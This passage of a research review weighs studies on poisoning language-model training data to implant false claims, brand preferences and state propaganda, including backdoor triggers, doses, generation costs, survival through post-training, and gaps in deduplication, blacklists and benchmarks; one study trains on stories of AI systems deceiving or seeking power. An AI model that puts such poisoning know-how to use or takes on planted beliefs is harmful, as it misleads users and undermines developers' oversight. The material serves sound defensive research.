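Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested directly how many documents it takes to make a model treat a false claim as true. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one of Meta's chat models, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims fell into four groups:

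| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Recent events the model could know about | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

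The model relied on the more plausible claims in tasks such as writing computer code, and it usually defended them when another model argued against them over four turns. The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate false statements from true ones. In a smaller model, the probes missed all of the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. They detected most of the less plausible claims.

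Trained beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single weight cannot describe such a model, because its answer depends on how the question is asked.

The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 planted documents. Implanting a claim typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and using more helped with implausible claims. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that implanted the backdoor. The ratio is not exact because the settings differ too much. The claims were implanted by fine-tuning on data that was half planted documents, a concentration that no campaign could reach in pretraining.

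The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training was a good predictor of success, explaining close to 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The easiest claims to plant are therefore those the model already treats as fairly probable, and a campaign's dose is hard to interpret without knowing what the model would have output anyway.

The apparent credibility of the source made little difference. The team rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models adopted the claim about equally in each case. It mattered much more whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. But models can respond to sources when the prompt contains conflicting information. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes tests in which a table from a civil registry contradicts one from a social media user. Showing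 the social media user's table twice could bias the answer towards it, and an instruction to consider the sources' credibility only partly corrected this.

Slocum and colleagues also found that, with the amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents taught the more plausible claims about as well as using a larger set. For one implausible claim, the share of answers that reflected it fell from 80 percent with 40,000 distinct documents to 50 percent with 2,000. Variety also mattered for questions that touched on a claim only indirectly. A campaign that copies the same few articles might therefore change answers to direct questions but have little effect on other answers.

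Writing the documents is not the obstacle. The researchers generated 40,000 of them for about $80 per claim and estimate that a cheaper model could have done it for $16.

### Cases near the boundary

Some narratives look much more like triggers than others. If a campaign invents an act of sabotage in a small town, nobody else has written about it, so *m* is zero. Most questions about it have to mention the town or the event, and that mention works much like a trigger. The results on events after a model's knowledge cutoff suggest that such claims can become deeply embedded in a model. But Slocum and colleagues created many of those claims by denying surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government, so the model already treated the false versions as likely.

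In the *Hubble* experiment, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus to supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the person's other details. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. A few copies of an invented story may therefore be enough for a model to complete it, but users rarely include most of the story in their question. Once journalists or fact-checkers write about an invented event, their accounts also compete with the invented one.

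A little-covered language is a harder case to judge. Few documents in it may discuss a given question, and state media already supply an unusually large share of the pages in languages such as Uyghur. But a multilingual model also learns from its other languages. The simple fraction can include this by counting each foreign document as a fraction *c* of a local one:

weight = *k* / (*k* + *m*_local + *c* × *m*_foreign).

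With 250 planted texts, 100 local texts and 100,000 foreign ones, the weight is 0.71 if nothing carries over between languages (*c* = 0), 0.19 if *c* is 0.01, and 0.02 if *c* is 0.1. Nobody knows the right value of *c*, and it probably differs between facts. Churina and colleagues translated the questions and found that planted falsehoods carried over imperfectly, so *c* is probably neither 0 nor 1. The campaign's advantage in a small language depends heavily on *c*, which can't be determined by counting local pages.

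Product names can come closest to real triggers. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, an ordinary first name could set off a backdoor, and one model learned five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language. If a company launches a product with a distinctive name and a rival writes nearly all the pages about it, a model asked about the product by name will have learned about it almost entirely from the rival. The web already contains a vast number of other pages about Boeing and Citroën, two of the names Graf and colleagues used in their preference experiments. Even for an unknown product, an effect tied to the name would not appear when someone asks which printer to buy without mentioning a brand, and a marketer would want to influence that answer too.

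A narrative built from true facts is the least like a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu studied a partial example from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had reported taking legal action against 183 people over fires, including 24 charged with lighting them deliberately. People on Facebook misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

The researchers wrote passages that paired each number with each wording and trained models on them. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson" led the models to assert such arrests in 58 percent of answers. Passages that referred to charges never had this effect, even when they gave the inflated number. Anyone who checked only the number would have missed the misleading wording.

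In that example the wording was still inaccurate. When every sentence is true and only the selection misleads, hardly any document contradicts the planted ones, and it is unclear what *m* should count. The competing texts are those that emphasize other aspects of the subject. The animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia are an example of selective emphasis, but the study of them did not test chatbots' answers. Tests that look for false statements would miss a shift in emphasis, and so would post-training that corrects false statements.

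### Does the threshold apply to obscure topics?

Sceptics can argue that the 250-document threshold is very weak evidence about narratives, because training a model to respond to a meaningless string with gibberish involves almost none of what makes a narrative hard to plant.

However, a campaign can target obscure topics instead of well-known facts. An obscure topic has little competing text, most questions about it include a rare name, and post-training probably never covers it. Planting a claim then becomes similar to planting a backdoor. This is a good reason to take obscure topics seriously, especially since users who ask about them are less likely to notice a false answer.

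For an obscure claim, studies of fact learning are better evidence than the backdoor experiment, because they measure whether a model can answer questions about something it has read. Their estimates range from 16 copies to 10,000 documents, depending on the test. The backdoor experiment's figure of 250 doesn't carry over, because a model has to reproduce the claim even when the wording changes, and models recall even undisputed facts less well when the same number of texts is spread through a larger corpus.

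There is a lot of competing text on the main subjects of Russian propaganda. Even if 22,000 pages from the Pravda network's English site survived filtering and all addressed one question about the war, a million other documents on that question would reduce their share to about 2 percent.

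## Experiments that shifted a model's preferences, and what survived later training

A campaign to influence a chatbot's users needs an effect that appears without a trigger and lasts through post-training. Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test of this in 2024. They planted text in pretraining data, trained models from scratch on that data, turned the models into chat assistants using clean data, and checked which effects remained.

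### Four attacks on the same kind of model

The team used OLMo's training code to build models in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, about 5 percent of a full OLMo run. Because of this shorter training, the largest model averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for the original OLMo of that size. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, on conversations chosen for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference training.

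In most runs, the team poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, or 100 million. Because the attacks targeted chatbots, all the poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. An outsider would not know how a developer marks the turns of a conversation, so the team used the formats of five other models and avoided the one its own models would later use.

| Attack | Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
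|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answers with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, at shares down to 0.001% |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted at 0.1%, except in the smallest model |
| Jailbreak | Obeys harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Belief manipulation | Favours one product over another, or a false answer over a true one | No | Persisted at 0.1% |

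"Persisted" means only that the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean model with the same post-training. The size of the difference varied widely. Some models produced gibberish for nearly every request that contained the trigger, while the shift in preferences was much smaller.

The team varied the dose only for the gibberish behaviour. The effect was clear at doses of 0.001 percent (1 million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001 percent (100,000 tokens). This fits the later experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 168,000 tokens of gibberish failed and 420,000 worked.

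For context extraction, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and recorded the largest part of the prompt that any of them revealed. They compared this with how much a clean model revealed when given a prompt designed to extract the text. The backdoor exposed more than the extraction prompt did in the larger models but less in the 604-million-parameter one, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions.

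Zhang and colleagues report in the 2025 conference version of their paper that the models could not reliably produce the jailbreak behaviour even before safety training. The failed jailbreak is therefore not evidence that post-training removes backdoors. Obeying a harmful request takes a coherent answer, and the models had apparently not learned to write one from the poisoned conversations. With the trigger in the prompt, they often wrote incoherent text. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, but they dropped this explanation from the conference version.

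In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training mostly failed to remove their backdoors. But they had installed the backdoors by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which someone who can only publish web pages can't do. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors installed this way, weakened others and left others intact.

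### The preference test

Belief manipulation is the attack closest to propaganda. Zhang and colleagues used 50 comparisons between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They chose which product to favour at random, and always favoured the wrong answer in the factual comparisons. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two answers, one supporting each side. They planted 40 of the questions with the favoured answer and kept the other ten for testing.

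In the main test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, not the text it generated, and counted a success if the planted side's answer was more probable. The poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, and the effect remained after preference training. The paper shows the increases only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points.

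The team never tried a dose below 0.1 percent for preferences, so the 0.001 percent figure in the paper's abstract applies only to gibberish. But the team apparently split the 0.1 percent among all 100 comparisons in a single training run for each model size. That leaves about 1 million tokens per comparison, or 0.001 percent of the corpus. At around 50 tokens per conversation, each comparison would have had about 20,000 planted conversations, made by repeating 40 distinct ones about 500 times each.

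The dose per claim was therefore much smaller than 0.1 percent. But training on all 100 comparisons may have made each claim more effective, since they all taught the model to give the same kind of short, one-sided answer. A campaign with a single claim would not have that advantage, and its copies would also have to get past deduplication, which Zhang and colleagues did not simulate.

### Smaller doses and plainer text

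Graf and colleagues, who developed the HALFLIFE estimate for comments, also trained models to find out whether such comments would have any effect. They used three of the earlier product pairs (Citroën/Renault, Boeing/Airbus and Pfizer/Moderna) and planted only one pair in each model. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, planted 40 and tested the model on the other 20. In one planted text, someone asks whether Boeing is the better manufacturer for cargo airlines, and the answer praises its freighters' range and reliability.

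They trained models in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. They tried doses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent of tokens in three formats, which labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", labelled them "Q" and "A", or left them unlabelled. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples but did no preference training.

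The score is how often a model gave the favoured brand's answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points higher this score was than a clean model's, before any fine-tuning, for text with "User" and "Assistant" labels. The number of poisoned tokens, calculated from each model's size, is in brackets.

| Parameters | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
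|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1.0 million) | +19.6 (10.4 million) |
| 709 million | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28.4 million) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

Clean models scored between 52 and 55 percent, and the highest dose raised the score only to about 73 percent. The increase may have been limited because every dose repeated the same 40 planted texts, and more copies would do little to help a model answer questions it had not seen. A campaign with more varied text might raise the score further.

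### Does the count or the share matter for preferences?

Graf and colleagues report that the effect before fine-tuning was roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at higher doses. At a dose of 0.1 percent, it hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This looks like evidence that preferences depend on the poisoned share of the corpus, unlike the gibberish backdoor, which depended on the number of poisoned documents.

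The lower doses suggest that the effect depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data. If the share determined the effect, each column of the table would be flat, but at 0.001 percent the effect almost quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. The effect rises from 3 points at 26,000 poisoned tokens to about 10 at 260,000 and about 18 at 2.6 million, then stops rising. The 0.1 percent column is flat because even its smallest dose, 2.6 million tokens, is enough to produce the maximum effect.

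Models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens sometimes shifted by similar amounts. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points with 284,000, although the poisoned share was ten times smaller in the larger model. At around 2.7 million poisoned tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The results differed more at slightly over half a million poisoned tokens, where the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the largest model by 11.2.

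This is an inference from a table that was not designed to answer the question. The larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of text. The share may still matter, with larger models learning more from the same share. Testing this would require varying the amount of clean text while keeping the model's size fixed, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish. Churina and colleagues' experiment can't answer the question either, because they raised the share of statements about a fact that were false while keeping the length of training the same, so the number of false statements rose too.

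If the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the corpus, an attacker could post far fewer comments. Matching the 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model by 11 points would take about 10,400 comments in the corpus. With 4 percent of posted comments surviving, the attacker would need to post about 260,000, compared with the 30 million needed to make up 0.001 percent of Dolma 3.

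The count may matter here because little other text compares the brands directly. The web contains a great deal about Boeing and Airbus, but probably few sentences about which has the better after-sales support. The result may therefore not carry over to political claims that are already widely discussed.

### What fine-tuning left

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The next table shows what remained, again in percentage points above a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The first three columns of results are for text with "User" and "Assistant" labels.

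| Parameters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, "Q" and "A" | 0.1%, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40 percent of its original shift, and the two largest kept 4 and 14 percent. At the lower doses, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth of its shift, which was smaller to begin with. The absolute size of the shift remaining in that model was almost the same across a hundredfold difference in dose.

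Part of the remaining effect may be noise. Each score is based on only 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs, and the table has no margins of error. In the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose had a smaller remaining effect than the lowest, which is hard to explain except as noise. But a small effect probably did survive, because all nine labelled-text results for the three largest models are positive, as are all the results for "Q" and "A".

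Text without labels had shifted the preferences of the two largest models by 17 to 18 points, but after fine-tuning it had no measurable effect on them. This is encouraging for developers because, of the three formats, this one is closest to a real comment or article, and it is harder to filter out than an imitation chat. But the unlabelled text still consisted of a question followed by its answer, and no model in this experiment trained on anything like a news story.

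The loss was much faster than the slow decay that Souly and colleagues saw when they continued pretraining on clean text. Examples that contradicted the planted preference can't explain it either, unless the chat data happened to compare these brands. The reason may be that fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, and larger models learn more from the same examples. Graf and colleagues used the same recipe at every size and did not test why the effect faded.

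The results of Zhang and colleagues count against extending the trend to conclude that a preference planted in a very large model would vanish completely. They found a lasting shift in models of up to 7 billion parameters, after both fine-tuning and preference training, and saw no clear relation between the shift and model size. Dose doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues used about 1 million tokens per comparison, while Graf and colleagues gave their largest model up to 52 million for a single one.

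The teams used different post-training data. Zhang and colleagues also planted each kind of conversation in five chat formats, which may have helped the preference carry over to a sixth. Either difference could be responsible. Putting both sets of models through the same post-training would be the obvious test, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Prose that outlasted post-training

Much larger amounts of ordinary prose can have a lasting effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it acts as one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and added roughly 1 percent synthetic text, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The added text described AI systems facing difficult choices, which they handled well in one model's data and by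 deceiving people or seeking power in another's.

The test described a situation and offered two actions, one acceptable and one harmful. Before post-training, the model trained without synthetic text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Stories of good behaviour lowered this to 9 percent, and stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51 percent. On questions about situations the synthetic text did not cover, the stories of good behaviour still had a large effect, but the stories of bad behaviour had none.

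All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with no added text. The effect of the bad stories reversed, and the model trained on them throughout pretraining now chose the harmful action less often than the model with no added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

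Timing also mattered. Adding about 500 million tokens of good stories at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading 5.5 billion throughout it. After post-training, the model given the stories at the end chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model given them throughout. Adding bad stories only at a late stage could also increase harmful choices, and the increase could last through post-training. The owner of an ordinary website can't control when its pages are used in training, and developers tend to use more carefully selected text towards the end.

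This is the best evidence that a planted attitude, stated in prose and without a trigger, can survive post-training in a model of several billion parameters. But the dose was very large. The team wrote about 2,800 documents in each direction for each of 2,671 situations. The added text was ten times the share that Zhang and colleagues used, and equal to about a tenth of all the text about AI that a keyword filter found in the corpus. The lasting effect of the good stories was also in the same direction as post-training, which aims to make models behave well. Post-training a Western chatbot would usually give Kremlin narratives no such support.

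### From a likelier sentence to a political answer

Both tests of brand preference compare two prepared answers. For a question *x*, the quantity that matters is

*m*(*x*) = log *p*(planted side's answer | *x*) − log *p*(rival answer | *x*),

and the test counts a success whenever *m* is above zero. Suppose a model gives the planted answer a probability of one in a million and the rival answer one in two million. The test counts this as a success, although the model would almost never write either sentence. It might say that both brands have their strengths.

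*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to testing methods, notes that comparing probabilities works even for small models and those that have not learned to follow instructions, whose writing may be too poor to judge. This supports using the method to measure preferences in Graf and colleagues' models, which were very small. But the guide also says that generated text better reflects how a model performs in actual use.

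Poisoning can change which of two answers a model rates as more probable much more than it changes what the model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 percent of the preference-training pairs were poisoned. The share of prompts for which the model gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the clean one rose from 6.5 to 98.7 percent for a Pythia model and from 1.3 to 99.6 percent for a Qwen model. But the models produced the attacker's answer much less reliably when they wrote their own responses to new prompts. Because the poison was in post-training, the size of this gap may not carry over to pretraining.

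Zhang and colleagues give a few examples of what their poisoned models wrote. After all post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up an area for each. A planted preference can therefore appear in a chatbot's own words. But the team chose these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often such answers occurred.

Political preferences show the same gap between probabilities and written answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described conflicts between two countries to seven chat models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. When they measured the probabilities of the two possible answers, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. When they asked it to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country.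 Google's Gemma had a preference against China, which became much stronger after it wrote out its reasoning. The two methods agreed on the favoured side for six of the seven models, so the probabilities are a fairly reliable measure of a preference's direction, but much less so of its strength.

The same study suggests that post-training can also create preferences, not just preserve or erase those a model learned earlier. Bladon and Bent also tested the version of each model from before post-training. Six of the seven were close to neutral on China, including Qwen, although it had trained mainly on Chinese-language text. The strong preference appeared only in the chat version. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the test may have missed preferences that the earlier versions could not express in a multiple-choice format. Even so, a chatbot that favours one country may have acquired that preference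 from its developer's post-training, and no one could tell from its answers alone whether a campaign had contributed.

A small planted shift would also be hard to find in political answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models a standard political questionnaire in 14 languages and found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which the same model's politics looked different in multiple-choice and open questions. In Graf and colleagues' largest fine-tuned models, the remaining shift was about 3 points or less. To detect a political shift of that size, researchers would have to ask about the same topic in many ways and compare the answers with those of a clean model.

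## Training on misleading articles and state-scripted news

The preference experiments used imitation chats and short questions and answers, but propagandists mostly write articles and posts. Three teams have trained models on misleading or slanted text of that kind, and one used real newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted.

### False medical articles in a pretraining corpus

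Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated a trigger-free attack on the Pile. They replaced a small part of its text with medical misinformation and compared models trained on the altered dataset with models trained on clean text.

According to the technology site TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write the false text. The team first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant material in one field with this text. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

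The team then tested a smaller amount of false text. In its best-known result, which Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The 2,000 articles are eight times the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiment, and at the low end of the 2,000 to 10,000 that Slocum and colleagues typically needed to implant a claim by fine-tuning.

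TechSpot also reports that more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001 percent dose. That number is hard to interpret alone because a clean model makes medical mistakes too. The modest 4.8 percent increase is more informative.

The planted articles made up 0.001 percent of the Pile but a far larger share of its text on vaccines, because most of the Pile has nothing to do with medicine. The 60 topics appeared in about 4.5 percent of its documents. If each of those documents covered only one topic, an average topic would take up 0.075 percent of the Pile, and the planted text would amount to about 1.3 percent of the text on such a topic. The share for vaccines is probably lower, since documents often cover several topics and people write more about vaccines than about most medical subjects.

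The team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2 70B, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Both the number of articles and the corpus are 20 times as large, so the estimate assumes that the share of poisoned text determines the effect. If the number of documents mattered instead, as it did for the gibberish backdoor, 2,000 articles would still be enough. If the planted articles have to compete with other text on the same subject, the number needed depends on how much the larger corpus contains about vaccines.

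*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) offers some support for the last possibility. It examined medical claims in models whose training data are public. In two of them, OLMo and Alpaca, the rate of unsupported claims in answers tracked the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than the number of such documents. This is a correlation, and popular false claims also differ from obscure ones in other ways.

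In the same study, models' answers depended on how a question was worded. When asked whether there was evidence for a false medical claim, chat models denied the claim in 85 percent of answers and supported it in 10 percent. Every model denied that vaccines contain microchips. But when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", two older models, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations. Researchers who only asked whether claims were true would have missed this.

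Alber and colleagues also found that standard tests did not detect the damage, as the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, where the team works, describes this as unexpected. But a benchmark covers a whole field, and few of its questions will touch on any one planted claim. A developer who checks only benchmark scores would probably miss a narrative shift as well.

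TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, nor changes to the prompt repaired the models. Fine-tuning did remove most of a planted brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the two experiments measured different things, so the results don't directly contradict each other. In Tian and Rizoiu's work on false capitals, later training corrected a false fact only if it covered that fact, which suggests one reason the medical errors lasted.

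Alber and colleagues did find a way to catch much of the misinformation. Their program compares medical phrases in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7 percent, which implies that about 80 percent of alarms were correct. Medicine has databases that most doctors accept, but nobody has a comparable one for questions such as who is to blame for a war.

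### Facebook posts about the bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu used misinformation that people had posted on Facebook. They continued training a Qwen3.5 model on posts claiming more than 180 arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76 percent of the training text, or about 4,500 tokens.

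The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 assertions. Seven of the nine public briefings included the claim. The models often repeated the story without the inflated number, so searching their answers for "183" would have missed much of the effect.

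The result varied more between training runs than the totals show. Each condition had three runs, differing only in random seed, and the models trained on the false posts made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. The posts also made up a far larger share of the training text than any campaign could expect in pretraining. Still, the experiment shows that claims from ordinary misleading prose can appear in answers to questions that don't ask about them, which backdoor experiments can't show.

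### News that the Chinese government scripted

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party writes articles that newspapers, including commercial ones, publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how training on such articles affects a model. This is the best available experiment on real state propaganda, and the paper combines it with five other studies of training data and commercial chatbots.

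The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and continued pretraining it separately on three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained scripted news. The second contained unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the first by topic, year and length. For the third, they drew random Chinese pages from CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, after removing pages that shared much wording with state texts.

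The team saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. It then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of the original Llama, fine-tuned in the same way, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50 percent would mean that neither model's answers were more favourable overall.

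After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so they totalled no more than 3.3 million tokens. This was the first version the team saved, so fewer examples might have been enough.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so the 80 percent can't be entirely due to the scripts. The comparisons between the sets help separate the causes:

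| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Random web pages against the original model | Extra training on Chinese text of any kind |
| Unscripted news against random web pages | The state-controlled press and the subjects it covers |
| Scripted news against unscripted news | Whether the government wrote the article |

Scripted news had the largest effect. Unscripted news from the same press on similar subjects had a smaller one, which is the strongest evidence that the government's wording matters. But the articles were matched by broad categories such as "local politics", so the scripted ones may still have covered different events.

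The comparison also leaves out part of the effect of state control. The unscripted articles also come from state-controlled newspapers, and even the random web pages come from an internet the state censors. To estimate the full effect, the researchers would need Chinese journalism about the same events from a press free of state control, but they chose a narrower question that they could answer well.

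When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". The pattern was less consistent on other questions. The model trained on web pages called China's local elections fair without reservation and wrongly described a multi-party system, while the one trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules.

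The score measures how often an answer is more favourable but not by how much, so a model that softened every answer by one adjective could score 100 percent. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive about China or not, and scripted news again had the largest effect. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more favourable to every government.

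The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean. These languages share written characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. How much training text in one language affects answers in another may therefore depend partly on how many tokens the languages share.

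### How closely this resembles pretraining

The experiment put the propaganda at the end of training, where text tends to have more influence, and Waight and colleagues call this an important complication. Propaganda that a crawler collects would normally be scattered among the rest of the training data.

The extra training also used only scripted news. The same 3.3 million tokens would make up just 0.00016 percent of the text if mixed into 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The experiment provides no evidence that so small a share would shift a model's politics, so the figure of 6,400 documents is not a threshold for how much propaganda a real campaign would need.

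Llama 2's training data contained little Chinese and probably little or no Chinese state text, which gave the team a fairly clean starting point. But it also contained few Chinese texts that could compete with the scripted news, so a model already trained on millions of Chinese pages might change less. The original model did call China autocratic when asked in Chinese, probably because of its English training data, so the scripted news still had to overcome an existing tendency. The team found similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it less likely that they depend on a peculiarity of Llama 2.

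The effect survived fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was light compared with what a commercial chatbot goes through, and it was mostly in English. Fine-tuning on the same instructions translated into Chinese made the effect of the scripted news smaller. The instructions were general, so the language of post-training seems to matter even when the content isn't political. A company that post-trains its chatbot thoroughly in Chinese might therefore weaken the influence without trying to.

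To save computing power, the team also trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and it kept the learning rate constant. Changing the size of the add-on made little difference, but Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate can matter a great deal. For these reasons, the experiment is good evidence that scripted news can push a model in the government's favour, but it doesn't reliably show how much scripted news a real corpus would have to contain.

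### Scripted text in real training data

The experiment can explain something about existing chatbots only if their developers trained them on such text. Waight and colleagues compared about 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held the scripted newspaper articles, and the other nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

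They measured how many five-word sequences two documents share:

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²),

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the number of times sequence *i* appears in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. The team counted a value of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above that limit and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

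About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Chinese Wikipedia supplied only 0.04 percent of the documents.

The political subset matters most for a model's answers about politics. If competition between texts works roughly as the simple fraction *k*/(*k* + *m*) suggests, a quarter of the documents on a subject could have a large influence even though the state's share of the whole corpus is under 2 percent. However, most matching pages shared only some passages with a state text, and many were collections of unrelated items, so the state's share of the words is lower than its share of the documents.

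These partial copies also explain how so much repeated text could remain after the corpus's makers removed duplicates, since a page that quotes three paragraphs of a scripted article isn't a duplicate of it. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. A developer who blocked all those domains would still train on the other 88 percent, so a blacklist like the one Tilde used against the Pravda sites would be much less effective here.

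Commercial models' training data are private, so the team instead gave these models the first 10 words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The official phrases were also harder to guess from the words alone. The models had therefore very probably seen this language in training, though possibly on one of the many sites that repeat it.

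### Answers in Chinese, in English and in 37 other languages

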